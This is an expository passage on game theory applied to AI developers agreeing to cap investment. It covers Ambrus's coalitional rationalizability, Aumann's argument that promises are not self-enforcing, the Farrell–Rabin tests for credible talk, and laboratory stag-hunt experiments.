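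The developers start with no particular beliefs about what the others will do and reach correct ones by reasoning, whereas a Nash equilibrium assumes correct beliefs from the start. Each can see that the others face the same payoffs and so have the same reason to rule out racing.

The argument barely depends on the exact numbers. Racing never yields more than 8 in this game, whatever the rivals do, and that is below 9. The same argument works in any one-shot game in which universal restraint gives every player more than any other outcome. For example, it removes racing from the one-shot version of Fudenberg and Koh's game at a hazard of 0.30, and from the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' game whenever a catastrophe would be harmful enough to make a moratorium an equilibrium. Racing was also an equilibrium in both games.

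The result reverses in the prisoner's dilemma variant, where universal capping pays 7 instead of 9 and racing is each developer's dominant strategy. Ambrus proves that a supported restriction by a single player amounts to removing strategies that are never a best response, so each developer removes capping on its own. An agreement among all three to cap can't prevent this, because a developer that expected the others to keep it would race and get 8 instead of 7. Only universal racing survives, and it pays each developer 4.

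A small change in the payoff from universal capping can therefore reverse the prediction. Coalitional rationalizability predicts that all three developers cap if that payoff is 8.01, but that they all race if it is 7.99. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the concept is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on than for forecasting it.

Economists have mostly applied the concept to other problems. The IDEAS database lists eight works that cite Ambrus's 2006 paper. Five are on game theory itself, and the others cover matching over several periods, pricing by two-sided platforms, and an experiment on communication. *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities* (2026) covers a related topic, pairing people who also care how everyone else is paired.

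The nearest use in AI research is in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025), which ranks possible agreements in the negotiation game Diplomacy by a "rationalizability score". The score separated kept agreements from broken ones better than a method based on approximate Nash equilibrium did, but despite its name, it is a different idea from Ambrus's. Models of AI races mostly use other tools. *Racing to Ruin* uses equilibrium analysis, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats a pause as dependent on monitoring and credible responses.

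### Groups with someone outside them

Two of the three developers can't support a cap by themselves. If both are sure that the third will race, and one of them caps, the other gets 3 by capping and 6 by racing, so it would break the restriction even though it trusts its partner. It would keep the restriction only if it thought the third was at least 75% likely to cap. A supported restriction has to hold under every belief about outsiders, so a cap by two developers doesn't qualify.

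Ambrus holds beliefs about outsiders fixed because players choose in secret. An outsider may or may not expect the group to keep to its restriction, but it cannot find out before it chooses.

Suppose a fourth lab stays out of the three developers' cap, and each of the three loses 5 if this lab races, whatever that developer does. Each developer then gets 9 from keeping the cap if the fourth lab holds back and 4 if it races. A developer that wants to break the cap can expect at most 7.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If the developers hold their expectations of the fourth lab fixed, keeping the cap is better by at least 1.5, so the restriction is still supported. Comparing the 4 from keeping the cap with the 7.5 from breaking it would be a mistake, because the fourth lab races in one case and holds back in the other, and breaking the cap does not cause it to hold back.

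The example is somewhat favorable to the cap, because the fourth lab's racing hurts the three developers without making them more inclined to race. In the original game it does both, which is why the pair's agreement collapsed.

### Repeating the procedure

Once the players have made all the supported restrictions they can find, fewer strategies remain, so the players hold a narrower range of beliefs and new restrictions may be supported. They repeat this until no group can find another supported restriction. The strategies that survive are called *coalitionally rationalizable*.

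The three-developer game needs only one round, but Ambrus gives an example with three voters that needs several. Each voter can stay at home or pay a small cost to vote for alternative A or alternative B, and the status quo remains unless at least two vote for the same alternative. Each voter gets 2 from their favorite outcome, 1 from their second choice and 0 from their last.

| Voter | Favorite | Second | Last |
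|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Status quo |
| 2 | A | Status quo | B |
| 3 | B | Status quo | A |

Each of the three outcomes can occur in some Nash equilibrium, and none of these equilibria is better than another for everybody. The procedure still singles one out. If voting costs 0.2, it goes like this:

1. Voter 3 would never pay to vote for A, the outcome that voter 3 likes least, and so removes that option.
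2. Voters 1 and 2 can now get 1.8 each for certain by both voting for A. Neither can get more than 1 in any other way, so they restrict themselves to A.
3. Voter 3 can't change the result and stays at home.

In this example, voters 1 and 2 each work out from the payoffs that the other will vote for A, even though they never meet and nobody announces anything.

Ambrus proves several results that make the procedure usable in any game with finitely many players and strategies. The most basic is that every player always has at least one strategy left, even though a player belongs to many groups that might want to remove different strategies. A player's most optimistic belief is the one that offers the highest payoff still possible. No group that includes the player can support a restriction that removes the best response to this belief, because no payoff inside the restriction could be strictly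 higher. In the three-developer game, the most optimistic belief is that both rivals will cap, and the best response is to cap, so capping always survives.

The order in which groups make their restrictions doesn't affect which strategies survive. A group that supports a restriction at one stage still supports it after other groups have made theirs, because a comparison that holds for every possible belief also holds for a smaller set of those beliefs. The developers therefore don't have to agree on which group reasons first.

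Supported restrictions are also self-enforcing, meaning that a player who believes everyone else will keep to the restriction has no best response outside it. Support requires any belief that makes breaking the restriction a best response to give a strictly lower expected payoff than any belief in which the others keep to it. If a single belief fit both descriptions, its expected payoff would have to be strictly lower than itself, which is impossible.

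The surviving set contains at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in randomized strategies, and every *strong equilibrium*, in which no group can gain by deviating jointly. But it may also contain outcomes that are not equilibria. Ambrus gives a game with a single Nash equilibrium in which the procedure removes nothing, because the players' expectations can continue to differ and be wrong.

### When group reasoning makes everyone worse off

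Ambrus finds that players who look for common gains often don't reach a *Pareto efficient* outcome, which is one where no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Coalitional rationalizability doesn't guarantee efficiency because small groups, as well as large ones, pursue their common gains.

His example has three players and a stable equilibrium that the procedure eliminates. The following payoffs have the same structure. If everyone stays put, each player gets 5. If players 1 and 2 switch strategies together, they each get 6 if player 3 stays put and 3 if player 3 also switches. If only player 3 switches, players 1 and 2 each get 1. Players 1 and 2 therefore gain by switching together whatever player 3 does, so they switch. Player 3 then gets 0 by staying put and 3 by switching, so player 3 switches too. Each player ends up with 3 instead of the 5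 they would have received if everyone had stayed put.

Players 1 and 2 would have done better if they could have committed not to act on their common interest. Ambrus calls this a coalitional version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary version, individuals have the same problem with their private interests. Two developers could undo a general cap in this way by breaking away together.

He does identify cases in which the result is efficient. If the same rationalizable outcome is best for every player, only that outcome survives. This holds in the three-developer game, where 9 is the highest payoff anyone can get and all three get it in the same outcome. The result is weaker for two-player games, where an equilibrium survives if no other equilibrium is better for both players, but other outcomes may survive too.

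### Two caps instead of one

The three-developer game has only one cap, and all three developers like it. The proposals of 2026 differ on what to limit. Larsen and Dean would cap compute for capabilities research, while Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity. Companies could easily disagree about which cap they prefer, because one company may be closer to Larsen and Dean's limit and another to Pachocki's.

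Suppose two developers each choose between cap A, cap B and racing. Developer 1 prefers cap A and developer 2 prefers cap B. If they choose different caps, they hold back in different ways and lose much of the benefit. Developer 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Developer 2: cap A | Developer 2: cap B | Developer 2: race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: cap A** | 9, 7 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Developer 1: cap B** | 5, 5 | 7, 9 | 0, 6 |
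| **Developer 1: race** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

There are three equilibria without randomization: both on cap A, both on cap B, and both racing. Ordinary rationalizability removes nothing.

Coalitional rationalizability eliminates racing. A developer that races gets at most 6. A developer that is sure its rival will choose one of the caps can expect at least 6.33 from the better of its own two caps. (For developer 1, the least favorable case is a one-third chance that developer 2 picks cap A, in which case both caps yield 6.33.) So both developers gain by ruling out racing, even though neither knows which cap the other will choose.

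The procedure then stops. Settling on cap A would require developer 2 to give up cap B, but developer 2 gets 9 if both choose cap B and only 7 if both choose cap A. Developer 1 has the same objection to giving up cap A. All four combinations of caps survive, including the two in which the developers choose different caps.

A mismatch is quite likely if neither developer has much idea what the other will do. Suppose developer 1 thinks developer 2 is equally likely to choose either cap. It expects 7 from cap A and 6 from cap B, so it picks cap A. Developer 2, reasoning the same way, picks cap B. Each gets 5, which is more than the 4 they would get from the race but less than the 7 or 9 they would get by choosing the same cap. Each developer will choose its favorite cap unless it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will choose the opposite one.

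Ambrus's *dollar-division game* has a similar structure. Three players vote secretly on how to split a dollar. If at least two propose the same division, they split it that way, and otherwise they lose it. Each player also gets $100 if all three propose divisions that give everybody at least a quarter. Ambrus compares the players to political parties forming a government after a war, when an international organization has promised a large amount of aid if they don't try to exclude anyone.

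A player who proposes something less generous is certain to lose the $100 and can gain at most a dollar, so the three players rule out all the ungenerous proposals. That still leaves a quarter of a dollar in dispute, and the theory doesn't determine who gets it or whether any two proposals will match. Coalition-proof equilibrium, an older concept that also allows for groups, makes no prediction in this game because no such equilibrium exists.

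Both games show why Ambrus lets groups agree on what to avoid without agreeing on what to do. He thinks earlier concepts ran into trouble because they required each group to settle on one exact plan. In the two-cap game, the developers clearly share an interest in not racing, but their interests conflict on everything else. A theory that handled only complete plans would have difficulty separating the shared interest from the conflict.

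An explicit agreement could also be useful in the two-cap game. Even if the developers have already ruled out racing, they still need to settle on a cap, and talking could help them do that, as it helped Susan and Roberto choose a restaurant. A developer that plans to use cap B wants its rival to use cap B too, so it has no reason to mislead the rival about its plan. In the original three-developer game, there is only one cap and it is already every developer's favorite, so developers that reason as Ambrus supposes have nothing left to agree on.

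### What the developers must be certain of

The procedure leaves unstated what the developers would have to believe about one another to reason this way. *Theories of Coalitional Rationality* (Ambrus, 2009) supplies these assumptions. A player is *certain* of something if the player assigns it probability 1. A group has *common certainty* of something if every member is certain of it, every member is certain that every member is certain of it, and so on without end.

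He then defines what it means for a group to be rational. Suppose its members have common certainty that play will stay within some set of strategies. (The set has to contain every best response to the beliefs it allows, so that the definition doesn't conflict with individual rationality.) If the group has a supported restriction given that set, a rational group keeps to it. A strategy is coalitionally rationalizable in this second sense if it is consistent with two assumptions:

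- Each player is individually rational.
- The players have common certainty that every coalition is rational.

In almost all games, including the three-developer game, the newer definition leads to the same strategies as the 2006 procedure. It can remove slightly more in games where some strategy makes sense only for a player that completely rules out certain choices by the others.

If the three developers have common certainty only that each is individually rational, racing remains possible, as it does under ordinary rationalizability. If they also have common certainty that the group of all three is rational, each is certain that the others will cap. This second belief is much stronger, and a developer's own rationality does not imply it. Anyone who uses coalitional rationalizability to argue that a cap is credible has to explain why a developer should be certain that its competitors reason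 as members of a group.

The 2009 paper also shows that there is no single correct definition of a group's best response. Members can have different beliefs and interests, so Ambrus considers a family of definitions that meet four fairly weak conditions. For instance, a definition has to be consistent with individual rationality, and it can't remove a member's best response to its most optimistic belief. In the three-developer game, capping survives under every definition in the family, but racing also survives under some of them. One of these is the most permissive definition, which is equivalent to ordinary rationalizability because it removes only strategies that are never an individual best response.

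Ambrus mentions another possible test, in which a restriction must give every member a higher payoff in every outcome it allows than in any outcome it excludes, holding outsiders' choices fixed. The single cap passes this test because its payoff of 9 is higher than any other in the game. The agreement not to race in the two-cap game fails because a mismatch gives a payoff of only 5, while racing against a capped rival gives 6. So the case against racing is weaker when the developers disagree about the cap, even though the main definition removes racing in both games.

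In *Bayesian Coalitional Rationality in Games*, Luo, Qiao and Yang call collective behavior rational if no group has a common belief that its members could all gain by tacitly agreeing to act differently. They prove that players can behave this way, and commonly believe that everyone does, without contradiction. The proof is not evidence that real competitors do.

Certainty is also a very high standard when a mistake means a large loss. In Ambrus's example, two players each choose between a safe strategy and a risky one. The safe strategy yields 99 whatever the other player does. The risky one yields 100 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the risky strategy is a supported restriction, because 100 is more than 99. But a player needs to be at least 99% confident that the other will choose the risky strategy for it to be worth choosing, and Ambrus accepts that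 this much confidence is unrealistic in many settings.

He therefore proposes a *cautious* version, in which a restriction must stay supported even if each member allows for some chance, up to a fixed limit, that the others in the group won't keep to it. With a limit above 1%, this version eliminates nothing from the game with the safe and risky strategies.

The cap can tolerate more doubt than that. If a developer thinks there is a chance d that its rivals won't both cap, the worst case is that they both race, and capping then yields 9(1 − d). This has to exceed 7.5, the most a developer can expect when it wants to race. The cautious version therefore rules out racing only when the limit on d is below one-sixth, or about 17%.

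That figure depends heavily on the payoff to a developer left capping alone. If that payoff is −20 instead of 0, the limit falls to 4%. The original version of the concept does not account for this difference, because it compares a kept cap only with situations in which a developer wants to race, and never with capping alone. It eliminates racing whether misplaced trust leaves a developer 4 or 4,000 worse off. For companies that might lose their position for good, this is probably the concept's biggest weakness.

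### Introspection instead of negotiation

The players in Ambrus's theory "do not explicitly make agreements with each other", although words such as "agreement" and "coalition" suggest negotiation. Each player works out separately, from payoffs that everybody knows, what each group would want to avoid. Ambrus leaves communication before play to future work because it raises questions he doesn't try to answer, such as whether every supported restriction stays credible once players can talk and whether talking makes new restrictions credible.

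Coalitional rationalizability is of limited use for assessing a pre-play agreement, because in the three-developer game it predicts that the developers will cap whether or not they have promised to. A promise is unnecessary if they all reason this way, and if they don't, the concept gives no reason to think that a promise would make them start. Ambrus suggests that talking beforehand could help players build the trust his concept requires. Aumann's objection calls this into question, because even a developer planning to race would be glad to make the promise.

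The theory also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge. Each developer has to know how much its rivals fear a catastrophe, and the rivals have to know that it knows. Companies can see some of each other's spending, but not how a rival's leaders weigh losing the lead against a shared catastrophe. If a developer thinks one of its rivals may have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the argument for removing racing no longer holds as it stands.

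### Games played over time

Coalitional rationalizability covers games in which everyone chooses once, from a finite list of strategies. The finite list matters little, since a set of spending levels can approximate a continuous choice, but the restriction to a single choice is more serious. At a hazard of 0.15, for example, Ambrus's procedure would remove pacing from the one-shot version of Fudenberg and Koh's game, although pacing is an equilibrium in their full model. A one-shot analysis can therefore rule out a cap that developers could sustain by watching each other.

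*Rationalizability for Social Environments* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2004) develops a separate concept, *social rationalizability*, that allows for moves over time. The model starts with a set of outcomes and specifies which groups can move from one outcome to another. All moves are public. Each member of a group either agrees to a proposed move or blocks it, and everyone looks ahead to the further moves that might follow. Players form beliefs about how the others will act and revise those beliefs when their observations contradict them.

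This suits a negotiated pause better in one respect. If a joint move to a cap requires everybody's consent, no developer can be the only one that caps at the moment of agreement. A developer can still lose out later if a rival can leave the cap without permission, and the result then depends on how the others can respond. The framework fits an AI race less well in that its players care only about where they end up, not how long it takes. In the race models, developers earn profits and risk disaster along the way.

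Herings and colleagues show that a group with several possible moves will coordinate on the one that is best for all its members, but this result depends on how the group chooses when its members have accepted more than one move. In the 2004 paper, the group follows a fixed ranking. *Social Rationalizability with Mediation* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2021) replaces the ranking with a mediator who can choose more freely. The mediator might pick the second of three moves when members have accepted all three, but the first when they have accepted only the first two. By accepting one move, a member can then change which of the others is chosen. With such a mediator, two players still reach the outcome that is best for both, but groups of three or more may fail to.

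Developers could face this problem even if they all ranked the possible caps in the same order. They would benefit from setting a rule for choosing among acceptable proposals before voting begins.

Repeated play adds a different difficulty. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) examines it with an equilibrium concept that also allows groups to deviate. Two players who always receive identical payoffs can guarantee themselves the best outcome however little they care about the future, because any plan that punished one would punish both, and they would abandon it together. If their interests differ even slightly, they lose this guarantee, because future play can punish one and spare the other, who then has no reason to join in a deviation. AI developers' interests differ by much more. In the three-developer game, a lone racer gets 8 while the two that cap get 3.

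## Whether agreeing to a cap gives reason to believe in it

In Ambrus's theory, the three developers cap investment without communicating, provided that each is certain the others reason as members of a group. Real developers are unlikely to be that certain. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann argued that a promise can't supply the missing certainty, because a player that intends to break an agreement also gains by making it.

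### Aumann's game

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and both face these payoffs:

| The player's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Defect | 8 | 7 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who can each hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. A hunter who goes after rabbits always eats, and she does slightly better if the other hunts stag and leaves the rabbits to her.

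Hunting stag pays best if both players do it, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If Calliope thinks that Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from hunting rabbits. Stag is better only if p is above 7/8. At p = 0.85, she expects 7.65 from stag and 7.85 from rabbits, so she should hunt rabbits.

Suppose Calliope thinks there is a 60% chance that Artemis will hunt stag. They meet, and Artemis promises to do so. If Artemis means it, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 9 with Calliope's help and nothing without it. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Calliope should keep her estimate at 60%, which is far too low for her to hunt stag.

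Baliga and Morris (2002) point out in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* that a false promise can be worth making even if it probably won't be believed. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag, and thinks there is a 30% chance that Calliope will believe her and hunt stag too, and a 70% chance that Calliope will ignore her and hunt rabbits. Artemis's expected payoff is 7.3 if she breaks the promise and hunts rabbits, but only 2.7 if she keeps it. Since she loses nothing by making the promise, she does best to promise stag and hunt rabbits.

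Aumann's title challenges the usual meaning of "self-enforcing", given, for example, in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (1994). An agreement to hunt stag is self-enforcing in that sense even if neither hunter has reason to expect the other to keep it.

### Two questions about the same game

Coalitional rationalizability nevertheless selects cooperation in Aumann's game. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, defecting yields an expected payoff of 7 + p. Defecting is a best response only when p is 7/8 or less, so a player who wants to defect can expect at most 7.875. A player who is sure the other will cooperate expects 9. Both players therefore prefer to rule out defection under every belief the test compares, which makes ruling it out a supported restriction for the pair and leaves only cooperation.

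Ambrus and Aumann can both be right, because Aumann asks what a listener can learn from a message, given what the speaker stands to gain by sending it, while Ambrus asks what players can infer from their common interest without communicating.

The 7/8 threshold matters to both arguments. Ambrus's cautious version stops selecting cooperation in this game once it allows a one-in-eight chance that the other player won't cooperate.

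Farrell and Rabin disagree with both. They think talk often helps people coordinate, and they propose two tests for when a listener should believe it.

### Two tests for a promise

A message about what the speaker will do is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out whenever they think the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if only a speaker who will carry it out wants the listener to believe it.

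Susan's remark about the restaurant passes both tests, and her promise to work hard in the prisoner's dilemma fails both. Artemis's promise to hunt stag passes the first test but fails the second. Baliga and Morris express the tests as inequalities, which show how the tests differ. In these, u(a, b) is the speaker's payoff when the speaker does a and the listener does b, and R(a) is the listener's best response to a.

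- The message "I will do a" is self-committing if u(a, R(a)) is greater than u(a′, R(a)) for every other action a′ open to the speaker.
- The game is self-signalling for the speaker if, for every action a, u(a, R(a)) is greater than u(a, b) for every other response b.

The first inequality compares the speaker's payoffs from different actions, with the listener's response held fixed. In Aumann's game, the promise to cooperate passes because, when the listener cooperates, the speaker gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. The second inequality compares the speaker's payoffs from different responses to the same action. The promise passes only if a speaker that plans to defect prefers that the other player defect too. It fails because that speaker gets 7 if the other player defects and 8 if the other player cooperates.

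According to Baliga and Morris, the view that the first test is enough comes from a 1988 paper by Farrell. On that view, players who can talk should always reach an equilibrium that is best for all of them. Aumann disagrees and requires the second test as well.

### Why spillovers matter

A promise fails the second test because of a *spillover*, an effect that one player's choice has on the other's payoff whatever the other does. Baliga and Morris isolate this effect with an example in which two firms can each invest in new software. Investing is the cooperative choice here, unlike in an AI race. It costs a firm 90, and it brings in 100 only if both firms invest. Each firm also receives x if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

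| The firm's choice | The other invests | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10 + x | −90 |
| Don't invest | x | 0 |

Investing is worthwhile for a firm that is at least 90% sure the other will invest. The value of x doesn't change this threshold, because when the other firm invests, the firm receives x whether or not it invests itself. But x does affect whether to believe a promise to invest. If x is 1, a firm that isn't going to invest still wants the other to, and will say whatever persuades it to. If x is −1, perhaps because a partner's upgrade causes it trouble, a firm that isn't going to invest doesn't want the other to invest either, so it has no reason to promise falsely.

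Raising x from −1 to 1 makes joint investment better for both firms and makes their promises less believable. Baliga and Morris prove a version of this for games in which one player has private information. In those games, a positive spillover can make talk useless.

When spillovers are positive and each player has more reason to cooperate the more the others do, one equilibrium is best for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1996 that no group of players can gain by jointly deviating from this equilibrium in a way its members would stick to. Baliga and Morris observe that this result suggests talk should be especially effective in such games, even though promises in them fail Aumann's test.

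### A promise to cap

The three-developer game has both of these features. Capping becomes more attractive as more rivals cap, since it yields 4 less than racing when neither rival caps, 3 less when one does and 1 more when both do. A developer that races also gains when its rivals cap, getting 4 if neither does, 6 if one does and 8 if both do.

A promise to cap is self-committing, because a developer does best by capping if its two rivals cap. It isn't self-signalling, because a developer that plans to race also gains from persuading its rivals to hold back. It gains 2 for each rival it persuades, compared with 1 for a successful lie in Aumann's game. A developer that plans to cap gains even more from persuading its rivals, since its payoff rises from 0 to 9. But either developer can make the promise without giving anything up, so rivals can't use it to tell them apart.

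A cap requires about as much trust as Aumann's game does. If a developer thinks its two rivals will decide independently and are equally likely to cap, capping is its best response only if it thinks each is at least 87% likely to do so. If three chief executives each put that probability at 80%, each expects a payoff of 6.72 from capping and 7.2 from racing. If Aumann is right, they can all sign an agreement to cap, sincerely hope that the others keep it, and still race.

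This spillover seems hard to avoid in the race models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's progress reduces a developer's profit. That harm creates the range of danger in which pacing and racing are both equilibria, where trust is necessary, and it also gives a racing developer a motive to lie.

Talk is more informative about which cap to adopt than about whether to race. In the game with caps A and B, a promise not to race still fails Aumann's test, because a developer that plans to race gets 6 if its rival holds back and 4 if it doesn't, so it has reason to make the promise anyway. But if the developers have already ruled out racing, they can believe each other's statements about which cap they will choose.

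They may still disagree about that choice. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helps the firms coordinate partially, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin compare the problem to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way. They cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favorite equilibrium, because it can always give up and let the other choose. In the two-cap game that would be 7, compared with 5 for a mismatch.

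*Let's talk it over* revisits Farrell's and Rabin's work, replacing their assumptions about rationality with a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead. It partly supports their account of how people use language, but suggests that the players' "agreements" do not reflect a fully shared understanding.

### When the speaker makes up its mind

Aumann's argument is strongest against a speaker who has already decided what to do. If Artemis has left her spear at home, her promise to hunt stag can't change what she hunts, and Calliope is right to ignore it. Farrell's defence fits a speaker who is still undecided. Artemis will then want to keep her word if she is more than 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her, and to break it if she is less sure. Calliope is right to believe her only in the first case.

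Players may all rely on promises, or none may, and both situations are stable because no player has a reason to switch alone. Talking therefore doesn't solve the original problem. Developers still have to guess whether the others will cap, and now they also have to guess whether the others take promises to cap seriously.

Farrell and Rabin give a general reason to expect people to take words seriously. Any game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker may as well talk nonsense. They consider this absurd for people who share a language. A listener normally starts from the literal meaning and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe it. In Aumann's game, though, the speaker would want her to believe it whether or not it was true, and Farrell and Rabin only suspect that talk would help anyway.

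The timing of a promise matters for AI developers because they make large investments well in advance. A developer that has already bought the chips and started a training run above the limit is in the same position as Artemis without her spear, so rivals learn little from its promise. Farrell's reasoning is more plausible when a developer makes the promise before drawing up its budget, since it may still be waiting to see what its rivals will do.

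Baliga and Morris mention that evolutionary models also tend to support Farrell's self-committing standard. In these models, players repeatedly meet at random, and messages acquire whatever meaning proves useful. But Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, regard such models as better suited to old games than to new ones, and a cap on AI investment would be a new game.

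### Players who think only a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling analyse Aumann's game with the same payoffs and offer another explanation of why talk might work. They assume that people reason to a limited depth. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player thinks the other is level 0, a level-2 player thinks the other is level 1, and so on. They also assume that people tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing.

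Without messages, no player above level 0 cooperates. A level-1 player assumes the other chooses at random, so it expects 4.5 from cooperating and 7.5 from defecting, and it defects. A level-2 player expects this and defects too, as does every higher level.

Now let one player send a message:

1. A level-0 sender chooses at random and has no reason to lie, so its message is true.
2. A level-1 receiver thinks it is hearing from a level-0 sender. It believes the message and cooperates if the sender promises to.
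3. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to believe it. It promises to cooperate and does so, because 9 is more than 8.
4. A level-2 receiver expects a level-1 sender, which would announce that it is going to defect. If it hears a promise to cooperate instead, it concludes that the sender is level 0 and honest, and cooperates.

Players at higher levels behave like level-2 players. Two players at level 2 or above therefore always cooperate after a message, although they would both defect without one. The message isn't self-signalling for them, but it reassures the receiver, who isn't certain that the sender is a clever strategist. In Aumann's argument the listener is certain of this, so a promise doesn't reassure them.

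The result depends on the slight preference for honesty. Ellingsen and Östling note that without it, messages have no effect in their model. They defend the assumption by noting that talk clearly matters in experiments, which is fair as a description of people but gives no independent reason to expect a particular company to prefer honesty. Level-1 players are also a problem, because a level-1 sender announces that it will defect and then does. When both players send messages, two level-1 players pick their messages at random and choose different actions half the time.

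The result for larger groups applies to the three-developer game. All three developers will cap if each thinks at least two steps ahead and all three send messages. If one developer stays silent, the reasoning fails. A level-1 developer that hears one rival promise to cap and nothing from the other assumes the silent rival is equally likely to cap or race. It expects 6 from capping and 7 from racing, so it races. A level-2 developer expects this and races as well, even though two of the three have promised to cap.

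### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying people to play stag hunts. In a typical experiment, participants play for several rounds, and the experimenters compare games in which neither player, one player, or both players can send a message. Ellingsen and Östling collect results from Cooper and colleagues (1992), Charness (2000), Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), Duffy and Feltovich (2002), and Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005). The table shows how often pairs reached the equilibrium that was better for both. A dash marks a condition for which Ellingsen and Östling give no figure.

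| Experiment | No messages | One player sends a message | Both players send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, first game | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, second game | – | – | 19% |
| Charness | – | 86% | – |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | – |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |

Cooper and colleagues' game leaves out the feature that worried Aumann, so their 91% doesn't decisively answer him. Clark, Kay and Sefton based their first game on Cooper's, and in it the safe choice pays the same whatever the other player does. A player who plans to play safe therefore gains nothing by misleading the other, so a promise to take the risk is believable even by Aumann's standard.

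Their second game was a more standard stag hunt, in which a player who plays safe does better if the other takes the risk. Even when both players sent messages, pairs reached the better equilibrium only 19% of the time. This result supports Aumann more than any other in the table, and the three-developer game has the same kind of payoffs. Without a figure for the same game with no messages, it is unclear how much the messages helped.

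Charness designed his experiment to test Aumann's conjecture, and the results count against it. Across three versions of the stag hunt, pairs reached the better equilibrium 86% of the time after one player sent a message. Baliga and Morris read this as evidence that a promise only has to be self-committing. Ambrus cites Charness, along with Cooper and colleagues, as some support for his view that talk can build the trust his theory requires.

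The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether both players should send messages. Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages worked much better than one-way messages, but Burton, Loomes and Sefton, who used somewhat different payoffs, found that they worked worse. Both teams found large differences between sessions, so what happened in the early rounds may have shaped the later ones. Burton, Loomes and Sefton also asked some participants for complete plans. By far the most common plan was to promise to cooperate and then do so only if the other player promised too. People who follow this plan don't promise in order to deceive, and they take the other player's promise seriously.

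The evidence is clearer for games in which each player prefers a different outcome, like the choice between two caps. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1989), players coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% when one of them could send a message, and 55% when both could. Developers who have already decided to hold back may therefore do better if only one of them proposes the limit.

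### Groups that depend on their weakest member

With more than two players, one defector can spoil the result for everyone. Economists study this with the *weak-link game*, in which each player picks a number and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number picked. All the players do best if they all pick the highest number, but a player who expects somebody to pick a low number should pick the same low number. Similarly, in the three-developer game, a single racer cuts the payoff from 9 to 3 for each of the two developers that cap.

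Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play such a game without messages, choosing numbers from 1 to 7. Over ten rounds, the lowest choice in every group fell to 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. Suspecting that one other player would play safe was enough reason to choose a low number.

Messages can help groups as well as pairs. Ellingsen and Östling cite Blume and Ortmann (2007) in particular as evidence that messages from all the players give a group the reassurance it needs, and they find the support more consistent for these group games than for the stag hunt. In a 2007 review of this research, Camerer and Weber warned that "the communication required to get large groups to efficiency is extreme". Every player has to send a message, and everyone has to know what all the messages were. A handful of AI developers could meet that condition more easily than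 a large group, but a private understanding between some of them would not meet it.

### From students to companies

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk helps only if it is self-signalling. In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, for example, a message that cost nothing to send raised coordination from 61% to 84%. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often AI developers would keep a promise to cap investment.

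A message that persuades most students to take a small risk in an experiment might not persuade an AI developer to risk its position in the race. A student who trusts the wrong person loses a small sum and plays again a few minutes later, but a developer may lose its position for good. The more a developer stands to lose, the surer it has to be that its rivals will keep to the cap.

Experimenters also don't know exactly which game their participants are playing, because people often care about more than the money, as Ellingsen and Östling point out. A student who dislikes lying to a classmate or letting one down has less to gain from deceit than the payoffs on the screen indicate. Farrell and Rabin likewise suspect that people lie less than game theory implies. They cite bargaining experiments in which participants who could talk did better than should have been possible if everyone lied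 whenever it benefited them.

It is unclear how much of this honesty carries over to companies. An executive who makes a promise may have to answer to investors who did not make it, or may leave before having to keep it. But the leaders of a few large developers know one another's records far better than anonymous students do, and they have more time to consider how breaking a promise would hurt them.

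Price-fixing is a closer parallel than the stag hunt, because the parties are companies and the subject is mutual restraint. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competitors producing freely until one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They interpret this as an offer to hold back until somebody cheats, then return to full production. If both firms are patient enough, the offer is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat also gains by making the offer, since it earns more until its rival notices. Antitrust law still discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support this. If such talk had no effect among real companies, there would be little reason to prohibit it.

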